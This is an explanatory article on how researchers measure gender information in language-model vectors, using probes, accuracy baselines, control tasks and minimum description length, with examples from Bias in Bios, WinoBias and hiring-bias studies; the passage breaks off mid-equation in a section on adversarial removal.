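# Measuring gender information in neural network representations: probe accuracy and minimum description length

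## What it means for a model to store gender information

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It turns each word into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and does all further computation on those vectors. The vectors can carry information about the people in a text, including whether a person is a man or a woman, even though nobody designed the network to record it. Researchers measure this information by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict gender from the vectors. Most report the probe's accuracy. Others use minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels to someone who already has the vectors.

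### From text to vectors

Much of the research on gender uses BERT, a Google model introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), and its close relative RoBERTa. BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token gets a starting vector that depends on the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes every token's vector using all the others. So "nurse" in a sentence with "she" ends up with a different vector from "nurse" in a sentence with "he". A token's representation at a given layer is the vector that layer produces for it.

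The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. The smaller version therefore produces 840 vectors for a text of 70 tokens, one per token in each layer. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) average over the tokens to get a single vector for a whole text. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) instead use the vector of a special marker placed before every text.

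The network's weights, 110 million in the smaller BERT, determine how each layer recomputes the vectors. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pretraining, Devlin and colleagues hid 15 percent of the tokens in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles, and adjusted the weights until the network predicted the hidden tokens well. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another. Pretraining uses no gender labels, but a network can better predict the missing word in "the nurse said that ___ was tired" if its vectors encode which pronouns go with which words. This is one plausible way for gender information to enter the vectors.

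After pretraining, engineers fine-tune the model by adding an output layer for a task, such as sorting biographies by occupation, and continuing to train on labelled examples. This training updates all the weights, so the representations change too.

Researchers can freeze a model, which means holding its weights fixed, either straight after pretraining or after fine-tuning. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) define a language model $f_\theta$ that maps a text to a vector and a classifier $g_\sigma$ that maps the vector to a label. Freezing the model fixes $\theta$, so training changes only $\sigma$. If the model weren't frozen, it could learn gender during the measurement, and the result would reveal little about what the vectors held beforehand.

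Saying that a model "stores" gender information is a fairly weak claim. It means that someone can predict the gender label better with the vector alone than with no information. It doesn't mean that the network has a dedicated place for gender, or that its outputs depend on this information.

### Why measure it

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model turns each CV into a vector, and a classifier scores the vector. If the vector also encodes the applicant's gender, the scores can depend on gender without anyone intending it. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar raise the same worry about systems that search CVs for candidates who match a job.

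Screening software like this is common. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys finding that more than 80 percent of US employers use AI tools in hiring. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit allege discrimination against women and other groups. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology assesses only qualifications.

Whether a model favours men or women has to be measured, and the result has changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave thirteen models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's, and asked whether to call each candidate back. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Of the twelve models released in 2024 or later, ten favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed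 no measurable gap. The direction may also depend on the setting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) contrasts such pro-female results with an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of the job advertisements it was given.

An audit like this measures only the model's yes-or-no answers. A model whose answers show no gender gap may still store gender information in its vectors. That information could affect its answers to another prompt, or a newly trained classifier could use it. This is the main reason to examine the vectors directly.

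### Whose gender?

In this literature, "gender" refers to several different labels. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan et al., 2020) distinguishes the gender of the person a text is about, the person it addresses and the person speaking. Work on representations mostly uses the gender of the person described and of the author or speaker. It also uses the gender stereotypically associated with an occupation, which is not a label for any individual.

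When the label is the gender of the person described, the text often contains explicit clues, such as a name, a pronoun or the word "husband". Author gender is usually harder to infer because the clues lie in topic and style. Lauscher and colleagues used product reviews whose writers had stated their gender, as well as social media posts. Their probe of a frozen RoBERTa model reached an average F1 score of 80.68 percent on Facebook posts by public figures but only 57.32 percent on posts by members of the US Congress. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) Some author labels don't refer to a real author. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), the label is the gender that a model attributes to a hypothetical child based on stereotyped phrases.

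The stereotype label for "nurse" is female because most nurses are women, even if the nurse in the sentence is a man. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls this stereotypical gender and contrasts it with factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning, as in "woman" or "sister".

A high score for one of these labels is poor evidence about another. Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier on the speaker's gender alone. Averaged over masculine and feminine examples, its accuracy was 78.2 percent for speakers but 47.0 percent for the people spoken about, below the 50 percent it would have scored by always answering "masculine". Part of that drop may come from the change in material, since the training data for speakers included restaurant reviews and film subtitles, while the data for people spoken about came largely from Wikipedia. A classifier trained on the gender of the people spoken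 about had a much smaller drop, from 70.4 percent for that label to 67.8 percent for speakers.

### Bias in Bios and WinoBias

Two datasets supply most of the labels. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. The gender label comes from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this label likely self-identified, because people usually write such biographies themselves, in the third person. Having both labels for every biography makes the dataset convenient for training an occupation classifier and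 for probing the underlying model.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also tried to remove gender from the texts by deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", a procedure known as scrubbing. They then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. A classifier that used only which words appeared scored 65.5 percent, and a neural network scored 68.2 percent. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most predictive, but so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

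*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, a dataset for testing coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. It has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, arranged in pairs such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" and the same sentence with "she". In both, the busy person is the physician. The version with "he" is pro-stereotypical, because US labour statistics put women at 38 percent of physicians, and the version with "she" is anti-stereotypical. A system free of this bias would do equally well on both. The three systems tested scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher on the pro-stereotypical sentences. *Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) found accuracy gaps of 33.6 to 36.8 points in three later models, from Meta's Llama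 family.

To probe on WinoBias, Orgad and colleagues hide the pronoun and take the vector of the occupation word, with the stereotype as its label. The probe therefore recovers a social expectation about a job, rather than the gender of a person as a probe on Bias in Bios does. The two-way label is also coarse, since it puts editors and secretaries in the same class even though women are 52 percent of editors and 95 percent of secretaries in the statistics behind WinoBias.

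### Two genders only

Nearly all of this work sorts people into male and female. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) finds that, among 150 language-processing papers that mention gender, 5.6 percent explicitly include non-binary identities and none treats gender as something that can change. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reviews 304 papers and finds that most use a binary variable. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) finds somewhat broader coverage in multilingual studies, of which about 68 percent represent only men and women, 17 percent consider non-binary people and 7.5 percent consider transgender people.

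The available data often limit a study to two gender categories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) uses two because the official US employment figures do. De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that their labels erase people who don't fit them.

A probe with two labels measures how well the vectors separate men from women, so its score doesn't show how a model represents someone who goes by "they" or a newer pronoun. There is reason to expect problems with these pronouns, since *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) reports that models handle them less accurately than "he" and "she". Dinan and colleagues added "neutral" and "unknown" labels, but their neutral class groups non-binary people with characters such as a magic tree.

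### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Intrinsic bias is measured in the representations, while extrinsic bias is measured in a system's performance or outputs on a task. In the notation of Orgad and colleagues, an intrinsic measure needs only the vectors and gender labels, but an extrinsic one needs the system's predictions and, usually, the correct answers.

The most common extrinsic measure for occupation classifiers is the true-positive-rate gap. The true positive rate for women surgeons is the share of women surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. For an occupation $y$, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted occupation, $Y$ the real one and $G$ the person's gender,

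$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{female},\, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=\text{male},\, Y=y).$$

De-Arteaga and colleagues report rates for surgeons that, applied to 200 people of each gender, come to this:

- Women: 109 of 200 labelled "surgeon", a rate of 54.5 percent.
- Men: 142 of 200 labelled "surgeon", a rate of 71 percent, so the gap is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 percentage points.

A recruiter who relied on this classifier to find surgeons would miss qualified women more often than qualified men. Women make up 14.6 percent of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6 percent of those the classifier correctly recognises, so the classifier worsens an existing imbalance. Across occupations, the gap between how often it recognises women and men correlates with the share of women in the occupation at 0.85, and at 0.74 after scrubbing.

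Intrinsic measures connect less directly to harm. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, give the example of a model in which men's names lie closer to career words and women's names to family words. It is unclear how this association, though it may look wrong, affects people who use the system. Testing whether gender information in the vectors predicts biased behaviour requires separate evidence, but about a third of the papers they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures.

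### Storing gender is not itself a harm

A model without any gender information would be a bad model because it could not work out whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a king and a queen. It also could not answer who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, an example from Limisiewicz and colleagues. They want a model to give "he" a high probability after "The king laughed because" but to show no such preference after "The salesperson laughed because".

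In speech translation, losing gender information can itself cause errors. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) studied translation from English into French, Italian and Spanish, where a phrase like "I was born" can take a different form for a woman. They probed three systems for the speaker's gender, using labels based on the pronouns speakers had declared. The older type of system stored gender clearly (probe F1 of 94.6 percent on average) and gave the correct form for 78.5 percent of the words that referred to women speakers. The system that stored it least (54.0 percent) defaulted to masculine forms and was correct for 14.3 percent of the words that referred to women and 90.3 percent of those that referred to men.

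Three systems are a small sample, and Fucci and colleagues do not simply recommend that models store more gender information. Inferring gender from a voice relies on a biometric marker, which raises ethical objections. But their result does show that a high probe score is not in itself a defect.

It is also hard to remove stereotyped gender information from a model while keeping factual gender information. Veloso and Schütze looked in Llama-3.1-8b for circuits, small subsets of the network's connections that suffice for a given task. The circuit for assigning a gender to stereotyped words such as "nurse" was also fully sufficient for assigning one to "she". When they switched off the neurons most responsible for stereotyped answers, the model also became much worse at factual gender.

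## Training a classifier to recover gender

A probe's score depends on the texts and the probe as well as the language model, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*. A statement such as "RoBERTa encodes gender with 90 percent accuracy" therefore means little unless the reader knows which texts and which probe were used.

### The procedure

Orgad and colleagues' work on Bias in Bios is a typical example. They needed labelled texts that the model had not seen during fine-tuning, so they set aside a quarter of the biographies. They then removed some of these so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

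Next they cut each biography off after 128 tokens and ran it through the frozen RoBERTa model. Most biographies probably fit within this limit, since De-Arteaga and colleagues give a median length of 72 tokens.

A probe needs one vector per text. Orgad and colleagues use the special marker's vector, which their occupation classifier also receives, so the probe measures how much gender information is available to that classifier. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens draws on the whole text but dilutes information that only one or two tokens carry.

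The result is a table with one row per biography, and each row holds 768 numbers and a gender label. Because the language model is frozen, these numbers never change, so training the probe on them is quick and takes little compute.

Finally, the probe has to predict gender for texts it didn't see in training. Otherwise, a classifier that merely repeated the labels it had seen would get a perfect score, according to the *Cross-validation* guide of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. With little data, researchers often use five-fold cross-validation. They split the data into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once, then average the five scores.

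Many studies train and test a classifier at every layer and report the best layer's accuracy. That accuracy is slightly too high if the study used the same test data to pick the layer and to score it, because some of the best layer's lead over the others is due to chance.

### Logistic regression and its loss

The most common probe is logistic regression, a standard method that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, cover in their chapter on text classification. It multiplies each entry of the vector $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

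$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the person is a woman, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. For a vector with two entries, $h = (2, -1)$, with weights $w = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $b = 0.1$, the sum is $1.6 - 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.2$, which gives $p = 0.77$. The probe predicts "woman" because 0.77 is above 0.5.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss. With $y_i = 1$ for a woman and $y_i = 0$ for a man, the loss over $N$ texts is

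$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

For each text, one of the two terms is zero, so the text contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. This contribution is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights by a small multiple of $(y - p)\,h$. If the person in the example is a woman and the multiplier is 0.1, one step changes the weights to about $(0.846, 0.477)$ and the constant to 0.123, which raises the probability from 0.77 to 0.79.

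Accuracy depends only on whether each probability is above or below 0.5, while the loss also depends on how far it is from 0.5. The table shows the probability of "woman" that three probes assign to the same four texts.

| Text | Correct label | Probe A | Probe B | Probe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | woman | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 3 | man | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
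| 4 | man | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| **Accuracy** | | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| **Loss** | | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.16 |

All three probes classify every text correctly except text 4. Probe A's predictions are confident when right and close to 0.5 when wrong, so its loss is low. Probe B's loss is only slightly below $\ln 2 = 0.69$, the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.5. Probe C's loss is much higher than 0.69 because it assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong label for text 4. Using base-2 logarithms gives the loss in bits, the unit used for description length.

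### Linear and MLP probes

Logistic regression is a linear probe, so each entry of the vector pushes the prediction in a fixed direction, whatever the other entries are. This means it cannot learn some patterns. For example, if women's vectors are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ and men's are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, no choice of weights classifies more than three of the four correctly, even though the vectors determine gender completely.

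An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe can solve this. It first computes intermediate values called hidden units, each a weighted sum with negative results replaced by zero, and then applies logistic regression to them. Here two hidden units are enough, one for $h_1 - h_2$ and one for $h_2 - h_1$. Their sum is 0 for both women and 1 for both men.

A linear probe on 768-number vectors has 769 parameters, while an MLP probe with 100 hidden units has 77,001. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger probes need more training data and may "learn the task" themselves, so a high score could come from what the probe learned rather than from the representations. Even a linear probe can be large relative to the data. With vectors of 3,072 numbers and 2,000 training texts, it has more weights than examples and can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly.

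Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. Those testing whether the information is present at all have reason to choose the most powerful probe available, since a weak one may miss it, while those testing whether it is easy to use tend to prefer a linear probe. According to Belinkov, a few studies found that more complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in much the same order. Orgad and colleagues used linear probes throughout. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) uses two-layer MLP probes, but to predict whether a model will give a stereotyped answer rather than to predict gender.

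### The majority-class baseline

Whether an accuracy of 63 percent is better than chance depends on how the labels are distributed. If 69 percent of the texts are about men, a classifier that ignores the text and always answers "male" scores 69 percent, which is called the majority-class baseline.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, used 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical residency programme, 69 percent of them for men. They replaced male words such as "he" and "father" with female equivalents, then fine-tuned three language models to predict the applicant's gender from the edited text. The best model reached 63.3 percent accuracy, which they describe as well above chance, but always answering "male" would have scored about 69 percent. These models were fine-tuned, whereas a probe is trained on a frozen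 model, but probe accuracy needs the same baseline comparison.

The letters still contain some gender information. The model correctly classified 40 percent of the letters for women and 74 percent of those for men, an average of 57 percent. This average is a better measure here than overall accuracy, because a classifier that ignores the text always scores 50 percent on it, however imbalanced the data.

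Alexander and colleagues' results for Llama 2 show how misleading accuracy can be on such data. When they masked the words that had most influenced the model's predictions and trained it again, its accuracy rose from 61.2 to 69.0 percent, but its average recognition rate fell from 56.3 to 50.0 percent. Always answering "male" would produce the same two scores, so the model's accuracy apparently rose because it had stopped telling men and women apart.

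The simplest remedy is to balance the data. For their gender classifiers, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept the 21 occupations with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender and drew 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each. This sets the baseline at 50 percent and prevents a classifier from using occupation to predict gender, since half of the nurses in the sample, for example, are men.

An upper bound on the score is also useful, and Belinkov describes studies that get one by training a dedicated model on the texts themselves. In the letters study, a model that saw the original pronouns and titles reached 99.9 percent.

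### Keeping names, templates and occupations apart

Accuracy on held-out texts can be misleading if they closely resemble the training texts. Each occupation in WinoBias appears in dozens of sentences, so a random split puts nearly every occupation in both the training and the test data. A probe could then learn a separate label for each occupation's vectors, such as "female" for "nurse" and "male" for "carpenter". It would score well on new sentences about nurses without having found anything that stereotypically female occupations have in common.

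Orgad and colleagues prevent this by sorting the data by occupation. They gradually add occupations to the training set and test the probe on occupations it hasn't been trained on.

The same problem arises with first names and sentence templates. If "Emily" is in both the training and test data, the probe may just recognise the name. If a dataset is made by filling in a few templates, the probe may rely on their quirks and fail on ordinary text. The remedy is to label each example with its group, such as its name or template, and split the data by group, for instance with scikit-learn's *sklearn.model_selection.GroupKFold*. Stratified splitting, which is more common, keeps the share of each gender equal across the parts but doesn't stop the same name from appearing in more than one.

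### Names and wording in a Llama model

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, used linear probes to compare two kinds of gender cue in the same prompts, writing style and a name. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters from a collection of chatbot conversations, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two ways. One version had features that linguists have found more common in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other was direct and plain. They added an instruction to each prompt to sign off with one of the most common men's or women's names in the 1990 US census.

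They ran 2,068 of these prompts through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta with 28 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over all tokens and trained logistic regression probes with five-fold stratified cross-validation. One probe predicted the gender associated with the name, and another the prompt's style of wording.

Both probes were most accurate at layer 5, where the wording probe reached 0.988 and the name probe 0.717. In most later layers the name probe scored between 0.61 and 0.68, while the wording probe stayed above 0.96. At layer 0, before the model has done any processing, both scored about 0.50. This is surprising for the wording probe, because even an average of unprocessed token vectors reflects how often words like "maybe" occur. The layer-by-layer figures therefore need some caution.

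Van Koevering and Field suggest that explicit identity cues take up less room in the model's representations than wording does. The name's position offers a simpler explanation. Unlike BERT, Llama computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. The name comes at the end of the prompt, so the vectors for the request contain no information about it. In a prompt of 50 tokens, a one-token name would supply 2 percent of the average of the token vectors, whereas hedges and pronouns are spread throughout the text.

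Unfamiliar names are unlikely to be the reason for the low score. The names were very common, and each appeared in a hundred or more prompts, so after a stratified split the probe had probably seen every test name in training. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) found that the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, when asked, gave the expected gender for 98 percent of the names on a different list. Despite the differences in model and names, it would be surprising if Llama-3.2-3B could not reliably identify "Mary" as a woman's name. A probe on the name's own token would be a fairer test.

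The score for wording is probably inflated for a different reason. The labels record which instructions GPT-4 followed, not the gender of any user, and GPT-4 seems to have exaggerated the women's style. People rated how much the prompts resembled real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, and the versions in women's style averaged 3.35, compared with 4.33 for those in men's style. Real men and women differ less in how they write, so predicting the gender of actual users with a probe would be much harder.

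The contrast mainly shows that this kind of probe detects a cue spread over a whole text far more easily than one confined to a single word. It is weak evidence about how well the model represents the gender of names. However, the model's replies fit the same pattern, since the wording affected how complex and formal they were, while the name had no measurable effect.

### Which cues remain after scrubbing

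A probe's score doesn't show which features of the text it depends on. In an ordinary biography, the most obvious candidates are names and pronouns, which scrubbing removes. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe identified gender with 90.7 percent accuracy on the original biographies and 68.8 percent on scrubbed ones. Guessing would score 50 percent on balanced data, so almost half of the probe's advantage over guessing remained after scrubbing.

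The 90.7 percent is lower than one might expect, because the labels come from the pronouns and a program that just searched the original text for "she" would be right nearly every time. Some information that is plain in the text is evidently hard for a linear probe to recover from a single vector.

To find the remaining cues, Orgad and colleagues used logistic regression, a classifier that is easy to interpret. They trained it on a bag of words, a representation that records which words a text contains but not their order. They then deleted the ten words that most strongly predicted each gender, retrained the classifier, and repeated the process. The words that predicted women included "husband", "women", "children", "nurse", "families" and "reading". Those that predicted men included "chief", "computer", "sports", "software" and "theory".

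Many of these words indicate gender because men and women tend to have different jobs. To see whether anything else was involved, they repeated the analysis on nurses alone, and differences remained. "Midwife", "providing" and "faculty" indicated women, while "emergency", "forces", "registered" and "president" indicated men. Some of this is due to specialisation within nursing, and some may be due to how people describe themselves.

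These lists come from a separate classifier that did not use RoBERTa's vectors, so they show which cues are left in the texts, but the probe may rely on others. The scrubbing was also less thorough than described. Orgad and colleagues say it removed words like "husband", yet "husband" is at the top of both lists for women. The original procedure of De-Arteaga and colleagues leaves that word in place. If Orgad and colleagues followed it, part of the 68.8 percent comes from words that state gender almost outright, rather than from topic or phrasing.

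A larger study that removed gender cues more thoroughly suggests that subtler cues matter too. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, paired 174,000 men's résumés with 174,000 women's that were similar in experience, degree, field and skills. They measured how well classifiers could tell them apart by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen man's résumé gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5. A bag-of-words classifier reached 0.85 on the full résumés, and still reached 0.75 after they removed names, gendered words and hobbies. BigBird, a relative of BERT built for long documents, reached 0.82 on the same stripped texts. Its higher score suggests that word order and context also carry gender information, though BigBird may just make better use of the individual words.

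The words most useful to BigBird included some that should have been deleted, such as "actress" and "his". Others indicated gender less directly. "Grace" and "hopper" were associated with women, presumably because of the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing, and "eagle" and "scout" were associated with men.

Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted increasing numbers of the words most predictive of gender. Removing 100 words barely changed the AUROC (0.81), removing 10,000 lowered it to 0.72, and removing 40,000 lowered it to 0.54. They deleted the words only from the test résumés and did not retrain the classifier, which might have learned to use the remaining cues, so these figures probably overstate how much gender information was gone. Once the AUROC had fallen to about 0.7, further deletions also made a second model worse at predicting which applicants got a callback, because many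 of the words that reveal gender also describe a person's work.

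## Why accuracy can mislead

A probe can score well on gender even when the network has learned little about it, because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. A low score can also mislead, because the vectors may contain plenty of gender information that a different test would find.

### Memorisation and control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. They paired this with a control task that used the same sentences, vectors and tags, but assigned the tags at random.

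Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, not for each occurrence. If "ran" gets tag 17, then 17 is the correct answer for every "ran" in the training and test sentences. The language model cannot have learned these tags, since they did not exist when it was trained. The probe has to identify the word from its vector, then output the tag it learned for that word. For a word absent from its training data, it can only guess.

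Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang calculated it for several probes on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

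The linear probe and the large MLP are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP is far better at learning arbitrary labels. The MLP's accuracy of 97.3 percent is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors encode grammar. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe, but it did not help here. Cutting the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 helped and barely reduced accuracy. The linear probe still learned 71.2 percent of the random labels, so even a simple probe can memorise a lot.

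A high control score shows that a probe could have achieved a good result by memorising, but not that it did, because using grammatical information in the vectors may be easier on the real task.

This ambiguity matters most when a larger probe is clearly more accurate. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. An MLP probe scored 92.3 percent and a simpler probe 89.0 percent, but the MLP scored higher still on the matching control task, at 93.0 percent. The extra 3.3 points could come from information that the simpler probe cannot extract, or from what the MLP learned on its own. Hewitt and Liang think the simpler probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure, and accept that an MLP may sometimes be the right choice.

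Memorisation can also distort comparisons between layers. On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Individual words may be easier for the probe to recognise in the first layer because that layer is closer to the original word vectors. The higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the first layer represents grammar better. Claims about which layer of a model holds the most gender information need the same caution.

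### Forty occupations, forty labels

The WinoBias stereotype labels have the same structure as a control task, since each of the 40 occupations has one fixed label that a probe can memorise.

Even a linear probe has enough capacity to memorise a label for each occupation. Suppose each occupation had a single vector of 768 numbers, and no vector were a weighted sum of the others. A linear probe could then fit all $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) ways of dividing the occupations into two classes. Real vectors for "nurse" vary from sentence to sentence, which makes the task harder, but they probably have enough in common for a probe to recognise the word. With an ordinary random split, the probe could score nearly as well on random labels as on the real stereotypes, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

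Orgad and colleagues prevent this by splitting the data by occupation. On unseen occupations, a probe can only score about 50 percent on random labels, because knowing the label of "carpenter" doesn't help predict the label of "nurse". Any reliable advantage over 50 percent must come from something that occupations with the same stereotype share.

Testing a probe on unseen occupations limits the number of independent test cases to the number of occupations, however many sentences the test includes. If a probe gives the same answer in every sentence about an occupation, a test on 10 unseen occupations amounts to 10 yes-or-no questions. Guessing gets at least 7 of them right with a probability of 176/1,024, or 17 percent. A score of 70 percent would therefore be weak evidence that the probe does better than guessing, even if the test covered hundreds of sentences.

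A probe could also predict the stereotypical gender of unseen occupations better than chance by detecting the type of work rather than gender itself. Many stereotypically male jobs involve manual work, and many stereotypically female ones involve care or office work.

For biographies, where first names recur, a comparable control task would assign each name a random label. The probe's score on this task would show how well it can recognise individual names.

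### Probes on untrained networks

A probe can do well even on a network that has learned nothing. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained some LSTMs (networks that read a sentence one word at a time) on tasks such as language modelling and translation, and left others with their initial random weights. They then trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech, using 100, 10 or 1 percent of the labelled sentences.

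| Labelled data for the probe | Untrained network | Language model trained on 63 million sentences | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 |
| 10 percent | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 percent | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

The last column gives the accuracy of a baseline that uses no network and assigns each word its most common tag in the labelled data. With all the data, the probe on the untrained network beat this baseline and came within about 3 points of the probe on the trained language model.

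Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights scramble the word vectors without destroying the information in them. The vector at one position still carries traces of the neighbouring words, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single vector. These probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks had apparently lost some information about exact words, so memorised word combinations are unlikely to explain their higher tagging scores.

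The same reasoning applies to gender. If a biography contains "she", an untrained network's vectors may retain a trace of that word, and a probe trained on enough biographies could learn to detect it. The network would then store gender information in the weak sense that its vectors help to predict the label, but that information would come from the text and not from anything the network had learned. To find out what training added, a researcher has to run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design, as Orgad and colleagues did with RoBERTa.

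The accuracy gap also depends on the amount of labelled data. The trained language model led by 3.1 points with all of the data and by 20.3 points with 1 percent of it. Accuracy after full training doesn't show how many examples the probe needed, whereas description length takes this into account.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the inner workings of neural networks in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and date the heyday of probing to 2016–2019. They stress that, although probing found many kinds of information in networks during those years, researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of that information shows.

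### An objection to control tasks

Control tasks assume that success with random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on OpenAI's language model GPT-2. If it held, a probe should do equally well on the control task with any network, so they compared the trained GPT-2 with a copy that had random weights. An MLP probe's control accuracy fell from 69.6 percent on the trained model to 45.7 percent on the random one, and a linear probe's fell from 48.8 to 35.8 percent. Control accuracy therefore also depends on the network's vectors, and presumably on how easily a probe can identify each word from them.

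Li and colleagues had noticed the problem because two checks on their prompting method gave conflicting results. The method puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and has the frozen model produce the label as its next token, without a probe. On the random GPT-2, prompting tagged parts of speech with 13.1 percent accuracy, barely above the 12.6 percent for always giving the most common tag, while the MLP probe reached 47.9 percent. By this check, prompting learned the least on its own. But on the trained model it had the highest control accuracy of the three methods, 74.5 percent, so its selectivity was the lowest, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe.

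The objection is sound, but control tasks are still useful. Hewitt and Liang already relied on the influence of the vectors when they used selectivity to compare ELMo's layers. The result does rule out treating selectivity as a property of the probe alone. Selectivity remains informative for comparing two probes that use the same vectors. When the vectors come from different models, a difference in selectivity may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise in one model's vectors.

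### When an adversary misses gender

Low scores cause the opposite problem. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried to train networks whose vectors would not reveal a writer's gender, age or race. Each network learned to predict either whether a tweet mentioned another user or whether its sentiment was positive. The gender experiment used tweets from 436 users, with men and women equally represented, so guessing would score 50 percent.

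They used a method called adversarial training. An LSTM, called the encoder, turns each tweet into a vector. One classifier predicts the main task from the vector, while a second, the adversary, predicts gender. The adversary learns to make its own loss as small as possible. The encoder learns to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{adversary}},$$

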